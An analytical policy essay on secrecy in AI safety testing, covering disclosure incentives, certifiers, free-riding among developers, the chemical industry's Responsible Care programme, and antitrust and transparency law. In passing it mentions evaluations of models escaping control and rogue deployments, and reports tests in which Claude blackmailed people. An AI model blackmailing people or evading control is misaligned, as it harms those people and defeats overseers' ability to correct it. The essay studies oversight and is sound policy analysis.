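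According to Smith, people often criticise this model for assuming that disclosure harms a firm equally whatever it reveals. The criticism applies to Anthropic, since revealing its most effective methods for speeding up research would harm it most. The missing passages could describe unusually impressive work, unusually poor safety, or both.

Companies sometimes reveal later that they withheld a result. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, considered managers who respond to bad news from another source by releasing information that shows things aren't as bad as investors feared. Investors can then work out that the managers had been withholding information. For example, if a university team claimed to have broken Corvane's safeguards in five minutes, Corvane might reply that a confidential test had taken twenty. This would make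 the safeguards look slightly better, but it would also reveal the earlier test.

### People are too trusting

The calculations so far assume that readers draw the right conclusions from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then chose an action. Players also reported what they believed about each other, so that the paper could compare those beliefs with what people did.

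Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about withheld information, at least without repeated feedback, so senders could benefit from withholding it.

This matters for AI testing because the public gets very little feedback. Repeat buyers soon learn what it means when a seller hides something, but someone who trusts an unlisted developer may never find out that it left an assessment after a bad result. The receivers were also too trusting in a fairly simple game, and a reader who doesn't know which companies took part has a harder problem. However, a large customer or a regulator has more at stake than a laboratory participant and can hire people to look for what a developer may be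 hiding.

Even a minority of trusting readers can make silence worthwhile for a low-scoring developer. Suppose again that scores run evenly from 0 to 100, and this time everyone knows that every developer has taken the test. A quarter of readers naively assume that a silent company has an average score of 50, while the rest reason correctly. A developer that cares about its average reputation across all readers will then stay silent if it scores below 20, as the bottom fifth of developers do. At exactly 20, a silent developer is rated 50 by the naive quarter and 10, the true average for silent developers, by everyone else. Its average rating is 20, the same as if it had published its score.

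### Certifiers that reveal very little

An outside certifier may not solve this. Its job is to find out what the seller knows, but it also chooses how much to tell the public. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that under certain conditions a monopoly certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard, and that it can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

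In an extreme example, products are worth anything from 0 to 100, spread evenly, and buyers can't tell them apart. The only certifier charges 49 and certifies every product whose seller pays. If buyers assume that any product without a certificate is worthless, they will pay nothing for it, but they will pay 50, the average value, for a certified one. Even the seller of a worthless product then gains 1 by buying a certificate. So every seller buys one, the certifier collects nearly all the money buyers spend, and buyers learn nothing about any product.

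Certifiers that award pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential, according to *Coarse Grades*, a paper on how certifiers report quality. The paper also compares two American energy labels, Energy Star and EnergyGuide. Energy Star is voluntary and shows only that a product has met a standard, whereas EnergyGuide is mandatory for large appliances and gives the expected energy use and cost. This is only one comparison, but a voluntary AI testing body would have a similar reason to prefer the less detailed label, since it has to persuade companies to take part.

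Lizzeri's result doesn't fit METR well, because METR takes no fees from AI companies. It would be more relevant to a body like the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI if members funded it, no other body competed with it, and customers treated membership as a sign of safety. Such a body could profit from a standard that every member passed.

Certification can still do some good. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that a certifier improves buyers' information and gives sellers a stronger incentive to provide good quality, although quality remains lower than it would be if buyers knew everything. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) adds that producers have no reason to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing. But when producers can choose how much effort to put into quality, the certifier has to reveal something to motivate them.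 AI developers can choose how much to spend on safeguards, so a body that gave every member the same logo would miss a chance to encourage them to spend more.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. That is encouraging for a field with several evaluators if they compete to inform the public, but they may instead compete to please the developers that give them access.

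### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

If a certificate can mean so little, the obvious alternative is to publish the evidence and let people judge it themselves. Ajeya Cotra argued for this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She helped produce METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face hack, but was writing in a personal capacity.

Cotra's argument starts from the lack of settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. She thinks most of the companies' safety claims are too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute, so talk of verification is premature. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for ways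 to test them, and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as they can.

Cotra gives three benefits of doing this. The first is that companies would learn from each other. They need to understand one another's methods well enough to try them on their own systems before they can agree on serious standards. Cotra says that researchers at AI companies already read rivals' papers and risk reports to learn these methods, but often find too little practical detail.

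The second benefit is that scientists outside the companies could take part effectively in the debate, which they currently know far too little to do. They also have different incentives, because a catastrophe would harm them but they stand to gain much less than company staff from faster progress. Cotra expects standards written with their help to balance safety and speed differently.

The third benefit is that outsiders could judge the investigators' work, which they can't do if investigators examine a company and report only a verdict. When investigators explain their evidence and methods, other scientists can spot the incompetent ones, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

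Companies could in theory get the first benefit through a private exchange between laboratories. Cotra says that people have tried this and that it is "very difficult in practice" because of social and legal obstacles to sharing details with competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's members do report exchanging jailbreaks and safety protocols confidentially, so private exchange is possible. But a jailbreak is short, and everyone wants to fix it. A detailed account of how a company trains its models to behave well is much longer and reveals much more about how it builds them.

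Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything, because they have limited time and companies will want to redact intellectual property. The Hugging Face report, for example, had an appendix on methods but left out the investigators' prompts and code. She still thinks a careful reader's interpretation of that report would be about as good as her own. This seems a little optimistic, because the investigators also admitted that worry about deterring developers affected some of their drafting decisions, and readers can't redo those decisions.

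Her first benefit also conflicts with McCandlish's later argument that publishing Anthropic's evidence would help rivals speed up. Both could be right about different evidence. Describing how a company monitors its agents would mostly help others monitor theirs, while listing the research tasks that agents do best would mostly help others go faster. Some evidence would do both, and companies have an incentive to claim that much of it would.

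### A private assessment may find more

The best reply to Cotra is that an evaluator can publish only what it has seen, and a developer that expects publication may show it less. Anthropic, for instance, probably would not have shown METR the evidence it later redacted if all of that evidence had to be made public.

Economic theory gives this reply only partial support. *The Role of Reputation in Firm's Voluntary Disclosure* (Park, 2015) compares a chief executive who discloses information publicly with one who does so privately. The executive can reveal more in private when disclosure has little effect on reputation, but more in public when the effect is large. So we can't assume that people are always franker in private. A developer with a reputation for openness to protect might tell the public things that it wouldn't bother to tell an evaluator whose report the public would never see.

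A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose again that 30% of developers have a serious problem. A fully public assessment finds the problem half the time and always reports it, while a confidential one finds it nine times out of ten but may not tell the public. Neither ever raises a false alarm. After a public assessment with no warning, the chance that the developer has a serious problem is

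(0.30 × 0.5) / (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70) = 0.18, or 18%.

If the confidential evaluator warns the public about 80% of the problems it finds, the corresponding figure is only 11%, so the public is better off with the confidential assessment. If it warns about only 30%, the figure is 24%, and the public would have learned more from the shallower public test. The confidential assessment and the public test are equally good when the evaluator warns the public about roughly 56% of the problems it finds.

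Readers don't know this percentage for any evaluator, which is why Cotra's third benefit is important. They can't judge how willing an evaluator is to report bad news from its verdicts alone. If it publishes its evidence in some cases, they have some basis for judging its verdicts in cases where it can't.

The calculation also leaves out what the developer does with the report. If the confidential assessment leads Corvane to fix a problem that a public one would have missed, the public is safer even though it has learned nothing. People who mainly want developers to fix their models can therefore reasonably accept more secrecy than people who want to decide whether to trust them.

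### Evaluators that want to be invited back

An evaluator that criticises a developer too harshly may be refused access next time, even if it doesn't need the developer's money. Evaluators can feel this pressure without being threatened, and may not notice that they are giving in to it. They might describe a weakness as "notable" rather than "serious", or leave a doubtful inference out of the summary, and each decision could be defensible on its own.

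Working with several developers helps an evaluator a little, because if it loses one it can carry on with the others. But the others will notice how it treated the first one. There are so few frontier developers that a reputation for being difficult could leave the evaluator unable to do most of the work it was set up to do.

Dependence can also mislead the public when every evaluator is perfectly honest, because the developer can choose between them. Suppose that Corvane has a 50% chance of a favourable review from any one evaluator, and that it privately commissions three reviews and allows only the best one to appear. If the evaluators judge independently, the chance of at least one favourable review is

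1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.875, or about 88%.

Pellam, which has a 90% chance of a favourable review from each evaluator, gets at least one from the three 99.9% of the time. A favourable review would be evidence that a developer was more like Pellam than Corvane if only one evaluator had reviewed it, but the best of three reviews is hardly any evidence.

Real evaluators would agree more often than this because they would be looking at the same model, so the true effect would be smaller. There is no evidence that a frontier developer has done this, but OpenAI's published contract terms on confidentiality and approval would allow something like it. To interpret a favourable review, readers would need to know how many other reviews the developer had commissioned, and even the evaluator that wrote it might not know that.

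### One company or the whole industry

The public can still trust some results when participants are hidden. If METR reports that Anthropic's monitoring has a weakness, readers need to know whether METR is competent, how much it saw and whether Anthropic removed anything important. Whether another company quit the same programme doesn't affect that finding, and a complete list of participants wouldn't make it more reliable.

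Claims about the industry are different because they depend on which developers are missing. In the first calculation, 9% of the developers that stayed had bad results, compared with 30% of the whole industry. A body that reported only the 9% figure would be accurate about its participants. But even if it had tested them all flawlessly, a reader who took that figure to describe the industry would underestimate the rate of bad results by a factor of more than three.

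When participants may be hidden, alarming claims are more reliable than reassuring ones. If a fifth company had secretly left METR's pilot because of bad results, the situation would be worse than METR described, but METR's warning about rogue deployments would still be correct. Similarly, UK AISI's 2024 jailbreak results were worrying regardless of which models it had left out.

The pilot found that the four companies' most capable models couldn't reason at length without writing it out. That was reassuring about those models, but the finding wouldn't hold for the whole industry if even one model elsewhere could do so. A company with such a model might also be especially keen to leave quietly, because the ability would be both a safety problem and a valuable trade secret.

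## Does secrecy let developers free-ride on the safety work of others?

A developer that quietly leaves a testing programme can still learn from what the others publish. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from a shared effort without contributing a fair share. People use the term for at least three situations, and secrecy affects each differently.

In the mildest form of free-riding, an outsider uses published findings and contributes none of its own. If Pellam publishes a better way to monitor agents, Corvane can copy it for nothing. Pellam loses little unless the method also helps Corvane compete, and the people who use Corvane's models are safer. But Pellam may not do the research in the first place if it has to pay for all of it. Trade associations have the same problem. Jennifer Nash, writing about their environmental codes, noted that firms can enjoy many of the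 collective benefits of membership, such as the results of lobbying, without joining. Secrecy doesn't cause this kind of free-riding, which depends on publication.

Members can also free-ride by taking what others share and giving little in return. Corvane might read every warning about jailbreaks but report only jailbreaks it fixed months ago. Whether it gets away with this depends on what the other members, rather than the public, can see.

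Finally, a developer that hasn't joined can escape blame because the public can't tell whether it is a secret member. If people know that some developers take part confidentially, Corvane can keep its status unclear without lying, by declining to comment. Only this kind of free-riding depends on hiding members' names from the public.

### Five developers

Suppose five developers can each contribute one safety finding. Each finding takes resources worth 3 to produce and is worth 1 to every developer, including its maker. A finding therefore yields 5 in total but leaves its maker with a net loss of 2.

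If all five contribute, each gets 5 − 3 = 2. If one stops, it gets 4 and the others get 4 − 3 = 1. If nobody contributes, each gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by holding back, whatever the others do, but all five do better if everyone contributes than if nobody does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to a harder decision, whether to slow AI development, where American developers and policymakers fear that acting alone would give China the lead.

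A developer gains from contributing only if something makes up the missing 2. Customers and politicians might put pressure on developers that visibly contribute nothing. Or the developers might share their findings only with contributors, so that a non-contributor loses the other four findings, worth 4. The table assumes that outside pressure sets a known non-contributor back by 3.

| Arrangement | Outside pressure avoided by contributing | Findings gained by contributing | Net gain from contributing |
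|---|---|---|---|
| The public sees who contributes, and everyone gets the findings | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Only members see who contributes, and everyone gets the findings | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Only members see who contributes, and only contributors get the findings | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Nobody sees who contributes, and every member gets the findings | 0 | 0 | −2 |

As long as members can see each other's contributions, secrecy towards the public therefore removes only one of the two reasons to contribute. If the body also hid contributions from members, perhaps to reassure nervous companies, it would remove both.

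Reserving the findings for contributors has limits too. With two contributors, each gets 2 − 3 = −1, and with three, each breaks even, so somebody has to organise at least four before anyone gains. The findings must also stay inside the group. If half their value reaches non-contributors, the reward for contributing falls from 4 to 2 and contributors only break even. This could easily happen in AI, where staff change jobs and talk to friends at other companies. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post on an online forum, quotes a former OpenAI employee as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally".

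Members also see only what a developer submits, so a developer that withholds a serious weakness can look the same as one that found nothing. Counting contributions doesn't solve this, because ten trivial warnings may be worth less than a single serious one. Members would need to judge the quality of each finding, but the best judges are usually competitors of the developer that supplied it.

### How secret members protect outsiders

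Secret membership can also help an outsider escape some blame. Using the same numbers, suppose two of the five developers contribute openly, one contributes secretly and two stay out. The body publishes the number of members but not all the names. The public knows that one of the three unlisted developers is a member, so it should reduce its blame of each by a third. The pressure on each falls from 3 to 2, which is only just enough to make contributing worthwhile.

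If two of the three unlisted developers were secret members, the pressure on each would fall to 1. The remaining outsider would have no reason to change its behaviour.

People may not assign blame this precisely. If they ignore the possibility of secret members, a company that stays out gains nothing from it. If they accept "we can't discuss our safety partnerships" as a complete answer, the company escapes all the blame. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but secret membership can only make it easier for a company to stay out unnoticed.

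### What happened in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a useful test of whether companies contribute without being forced to. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most of the public didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so an accident at one company also hurt the reputations of companies that were careful about safety.

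In 1989 the chemical industry's main trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress every year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the first major study the association hadn't expelled any member for failing to comply.

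King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care with non-members. They used 1987 to 1996 data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories have to report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

Members tended to be larger than non-members and made different products, so comparing total emissions would have been misleading. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each year and branch of the industry, and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure. A company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size, so it counted as dirty only if its plants polluted more, on average, than similar ones.

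Dirtier companies and companies in dirtier branches of the industry were more likely to be members. Larger companies, those that concentrated on chemicals and those with well-known names also joined more often. The last three groups had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, so they had a reason to help improve it even if others didn't. In the five-developer example, a developer that gained 4 from each finding instead of 1 would contribute without any pressure.

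King and Lenox then found that members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branch of the industry. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that allowed for permanent differences between companies, but that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about concluding that membership slowed improvement, but more confident that it hadn't sped it up.

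They suggested that membership can work as a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike, which should concern anyone designing a testing body. After an accident, a company can cite its membership as evidence that it wasn't negligent, without having to do much else, and this protection is most useful to the dirtiest companies.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the period, and it improved faster after Responsible Care began. But members improved no faster than before, so the acceleration came from non-members. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have drawn public attention to non-members. If so, it worked best on companies that had visibly stayed out, and secret membership would have undermined this effect because nobody could have told which companies those were.

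This is only one interpretation. Members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more accurately. If their early figures were too high, some of their slower improvement might also be an artefact. The analysis also accounted for only a small part of the variation in how quickly companies improved.

### Why the programme didn't collapse

It is odd that so many companies stayed if members could get away with doing little and outsiders shared in the better reputation. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, used ten years of chemical industry data to examine whether companies stayed for a benefit that only members received or to sustain a programme that benefited the whole industry. The evidence fitted the second explanation.

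Developers can have a selfish reason to keep contributing even when another developer free-rides. Suppose the five developers' scheme needs four contributors to survive and has exactly four. Each contributor gets a benefit of 4 and gives up 3, for a net gain of 1. If one leaves, the scheme ends and it gets 0, so it stays. The fifth developer gets 4 without contributing. The others may resent this, but none of them would gain by doing the same.

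In a small group of frontier developers, each would know that its departure might end the scheme, but only if it knew how many members there were. A confidential member that thinks the body has ten others will feel free to do nothing, even if there are only three.

### Did independent certification help?

The chemical industry later tightened the programme by requiring members, from 2005, to obtain certification from an outside auditor. Two studies compared members with other American chemical plants before and after the change. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined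 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Both studies tried to account for companies choosing whether to join.

King gave a more favourable account in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, writing that the industry had responded constructively to his and Lenox's criticism by changing the programme's leadership and adding outside verification and a system for disciplining members. He cited later research that found participants were more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing the generation of toxic chemicals. But that research came out in 2005, the year certification became compulsory, so it provides little evidence about the effects of certification. King also cited evidence that Responsible Care had raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing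 public concern, but a successful smoke screen would have the same effect.

The studies from 2018 and 2019 are better evidence on this question because they cover several years after the change. They don't prove that certification is useless, since an average effect of zero could hide improvements at some plants, and small changes in something as rare as an accident are hard to detect. But they are reason to doubt that adding an auditor is enough. The original codes required companies to have certain procedures but didn't limit their emissions. A company audited against standards of that kind can pass every audit and pollute as much as before. Likewise, an AI developer could pass an audit of its testing procedures even if its model fails the tests.

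### How far the comparison goes

The companies in Responsible Care were publicly known, so the programme can't directly show the effects of secret membership. It resembles the AI bodies that name their members but keep the results private, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could become one of them.

Secrecy would probably have had two opposite effects. A company can't use a secret membership to distract from a poor record, except perhaps later in court, so the dirtiest companies would have had less reason to join. Those that did join might have been more interested in learning something. But secrecy would also have reduced the pressure on outsiders, which, on King and Lenox's interpretation, is what did some good.

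American law required every sizeable chemical plant to report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined an industry program. Without those reports, nobody could have found out that the program's members were doing badly. King and Lenox warned that a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable public record of how often each developer's models deceive people or escape their controls, so a testing body with the same failings could operate for years without outsiders being able to prove that it was failing.

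On the other hand, there are only a handful of frontier developers, whereas there were about 1,500 chemical companies. Members of a small group notice more easily who isn't contributing, and peer pressure seems to have worked better among nuclear operators, who were far fewer.

### The argument over closed-door research

Some people think developers should publish nearly all their safety research, while others think much of it should be shared privately or not at all. *On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for withholding important work for commercial reasons. A developer might want to be known as the only safe one, or to be ready before its rivals when rules tighten. It might also have found a safeguard that works but costs too much to use, and want to avoid questions about why it isn't using it. According to the post, though, most work probably goes unpublished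 for more ordinary reasons, such as the time it takes to write a paper.

The evidence from inside the companies is mixed. According to the post, Calvin French-Owen wrote after leaving OpenAI that most of its safety work wasn't published. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of the research relevant to existential risk had been published, although he thought he might be better than most at ignoring pushback. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had faced pushback on several projects. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two people at Anthropic described a freer policy, in which staff weighed the usefulness of publishing against the effort. These are a few people's recollections from 2025 or earlier, and policies may have changed since.

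Self-driving car companies have already hoarded safety data. The post cites a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, who interviewed people in the industry about why companies kept crash data to themselves. Interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage rather than a public good, and one called data "the new gold".

The main argument against secrecy is that it wastes resources. If all five developers in the example need the same finding and each works it out alone, they spend a total of 15 on something one of them could have supplied for 3. Researchers outside the companies also have to guess what the developers have already done. They may repeat that work, or neglect an obvious question because they assume some developer has answered it. A company may also release a model that another company already knew how to make safer.

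The post also gives an opposing argument, that free-riding is a reason for secrecy. A developer that can't copy its rivals' safety work has to build its own safety team. That team will understand the methods better, and the money spent on it won't go into making models more capable. This seems right only if something forces the developer to act. In the example, nobody spends 3 to gain 1, so if Corvane couldn't copy Pellam's work, it would more likely go without. The post assumes some pressure from regulation or the public, but a developer under strong pressure would probably invest in safety anyway.

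A better argument for secrecy, similar to McCandlish's defence of Anthropic's redactions, is that some safety research also makes models more capable. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* applies this to interpretability, the study of how models work internally. It proposes that researchers whose insights could significantly advance capabilities stop publishing them, and share them freely within a network of people from different organisations who have promised not to use them for that purpose. A commenter on the closed-door post said much the same about scalable oversight, the use of methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. But an ordinary industry group of rival developers would find it hard to enforce a promise not to use shared insights to advance capabilities.

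Private exchange may also lead companies to share research they would otherwise keep to themselves. After Anthropic published tests in which its model Claude blackmailed people, another commenter complained that the press had punished it for being open. In the same discussion, the post's author suggested that executives might share research on extreme risks with other developers even if they wouldn't publish it, because they would worry less about publicity. That is plausible, and it would make a private channel better than not sharing the research at all. But once the channel exists, nervous lawyers may use it for papers they would previously have let researchers publish. No one has measured which effect is larger.

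### Locking out a dangerous developer

The example so far includes only what developers gain, but the public also gains when developers use a finding. Reserving findings for contributors may therefore not be a good idea, even if it stops free-riding.

Suppose the public gains 2 each time a developer uses a finding, and four developers contribute one finding each while Corvane contributes none. If the four lock Corvane out, each of them uses all four findings, and the public gains 4 × 4 × 2 = 32. If they share with Corvane and all four keep contributing, five developers use four findings, and the public gains 4 × 5 × 2 = 40. But if sharing leads even one of the four to stop contributing, five developers use three findings, and the public gains 3 × 5 × 2 = 30, less than if Corvane had been locked out.

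If Corvane is more dangerous than the others, so that the public gains 6 instead of 2 whenever Corvane uses a finding, locking it out still yields 32. Sharing yields 4 × (4 × 2 + 6) = 56 if everyone keeps contributing, 42 if one contributor stops and 28 if two do. Sharing is now better for the public than locking Corvane out even if one contributor stops, but not if two do. This version may be more realistic, since a developer that won't pay for safety research is quite likely to be careless in other ways.

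The threat to lock Corvane out is also hard to believe when the danger is serious. If Pellam learns that a simple trick makes Corvane's model help with biological weapons, Pellam's staff will want Corvane to know, because they are at risk along with everyone else. Corvane can predict this, so it will expect to hear the most important warnings whether or not it contributes, and the less urgent findings may not be worth 2 to it. The Frontier Model Forum's plan to try exchanging information with non-members suggests that its members see some value in sharing information with outsiders.

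Customers are unlikely to supply the missing incentive. A commenter on the closed-door post pointed out that a business has little reason to choose a supplier because it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe, since the business would bear only a tiny share of the harm. Companies care too little about their own greenhouse gas emissions for the same reason. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files, so developers have a commercial reason to do that research and keep it to themselves. They have much less reason to fund research that matters only in a catastrophe, or to keep its findings secret.

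## What does the law allow to stay secret?

Frontier developers compete with each other, so competition law limits what they may agree on when they share warnings or adopt common tests. Separate transparency laws restrict what they may keep secret. Neither set of laws deals directly with secret membership of a testing body, so a developer's lawyers have to infer from rules about other things whether it is allowed.

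### Why private meetings between rivals look suspicious

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint promise to delay new models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to keep products off the market.

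Safety may not be a good defence against an antitrust claim. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who weren't the companies' customers. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue even if federal officials don't.

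Shared testing standards carry a milder version of this risk. Suppose Pellam, Corvane and three rivals meet privately and agree that none of them will sell a model until it has passed a four-month test. The test may be a good idea, but it delays every member's products, and a small competitor may be unable to afford it. If the meeting notes show that the five also discussed prices or launch dates, the safety purpose will look like an excuse. Meeting in private is legal in itself, but the companies then have no outside witness to what they discussed.

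Warnings about attacks are much safer to exchange, because a jailbreak reveals nothing about a rival's future prices or release dates. Several antitrust experts pointed to a past statement by the American authorities that companies may share information on cybersecurity, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Old test results are usually safer to share than future plans, and pooled figures are safer than individual ones. But people who worry about dangerous models often want to know about future plans, such as when a training run will start and what the developer expects the model to be able to do.

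A neutral intermediary helps because rivals don't need to see each other's information. Corvane can tell an evaluator its launch date so that the evaluator can schedule tests, without Pellam finding out. The American authorities used to give health-care companies a rule of thumb for such exchanges. A third party had to collect the data, the data had to be more than three months old, and every published figure had to combine data from at least five companies, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. The authorities withdrew that guidance in 2023, so it no longer protects anyone, but it still shows why having few participants is a problem. Five frontier developers would barely have met the minimum, and would have failed the test if one had supplied 30% of the data.

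Using an intermediary doesn't make every agreement legally safe. Felstead considers a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which, if a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause work on it and other developers would pause work on similar models. He thinks the scheme would be easier to defend if each developer signed its own contract with a shared auditor than if the developers made a pact with each other. But one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. An auditor that only reports its findings and lets each developer decide what to do avoids most of this problem.

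Felstead also points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove in court that an agreement existed.

In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some protection under antitrust law. Courts apply the rule of reason to them, and companies that notify the government are liable for only actual damages instead of triple damages. The notice has to identify the companies, and the government publishes it, so a developer can't get the limit on damages and keep its membership secret. The act doesn't cover agreements about when to sell the resulting products, so it would do little to protect an agreement to pause.

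### The argument over a waiver

When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A few days later Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they were seeking barriers that would protect them from new competitors. The Indian Express reported that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and that he didn't name Anthropic.

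OpenAI disagreed with Anthropic. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and that he saw no need for a waiver to let the three discuss it. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere and had accused the big laboratories of forming a cartel, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

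Amodei and Lehane could both be right, because they may have had different conversations in mind. Comparing ways to test a model probably doesn't need a waiver, but agreeing on how fast to build the next one might. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Ferguson's and Gomez's objections are much more persuasive against a broad exemption than against a narrow one. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that lawmakers and smaller technology companies had the same concern and asked whether a waiver would strengthen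 the largest firms.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports, and don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's remark that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption as evidence of intent.

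These are only allegations, but other companies' lawyers will have noticed that the plaintiffs built their case from what executives said in public. Some may advise their clients to say less in public. That could easily backfire, because if a judge lets a case like this go ahead, the plaintiffs can usually demand internal emails and meeting records. A secret agreement would then come out in court, and the secrecy would make it look worse.

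Companies can also test each other's products without agreeing on how fast to develop them. *AI Round-Up* (2026), by the law firm Fladgate, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a contract to test each other's commercially available models for weaknesses. The contract would guarantee that neither company kept the other's data. Because the models are already on sale, testing them would reveal much less about future competition than exchanging unreleased models would.

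### Three American states

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also summarise how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

A large developer therefore can't lawfully omit that outsiders helped with those assessments. But it could probably comply by writing that "an outside organisation carried out our biological tests" without naming it. It couldn't claim that it had used no outsiders, because the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It may redact trade secrets and some security information, but it has to describe what sort of material it removed and why, unless the description would reveal too much. This description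 is similar to a redaction statement, except that the developer writes it instead of the evaluator.

SB 53 still leaves room for a developer to drop a model after a bad test without disclosing the result. Suppose Corvane lets an outside body test a new model, gets a terrible result and abandons the model. Because Corvane never releases it, the company doesn't have to publish a report on it. Corvane might also argue that a voluntary test wasn't part of the risk assessment that the law covers. The law also doesn't require Corvane to list the testing bodies it belongs to.

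California's officials don't automatically learn much more about outside testers than the public does. Large developers have to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the law doesn't specifically require them to name evaluators in these summaries. The rules may become stricter, since in September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a group of experts to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws.

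New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so it should let developers keep much the same information secret. A large developer would have to disclose that outsiders helped assess a model it was releasing, but could probably leave out their names.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits. A developer subject to a rule like that can't really hide from the public that it is audited, because anyone can read the statute, and it would struggle to hide a required audit from the officials who enforce the law. But the public may still not know who did the audit or what they found, depending on what the developer has to publish. An audit requirement doesn't reveal whether the developer has voluntarily joined other testing schemes.

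### The European Union and Britain

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators much more information than it gives the public. Its rules for general-purpose models, which include the models behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers must keep technical documentation about their models and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. For the most powerful models, the documentation must describe any internal or external adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The act doesn't require developers to publish this documentation, and officials must protect the trade secrets in it.

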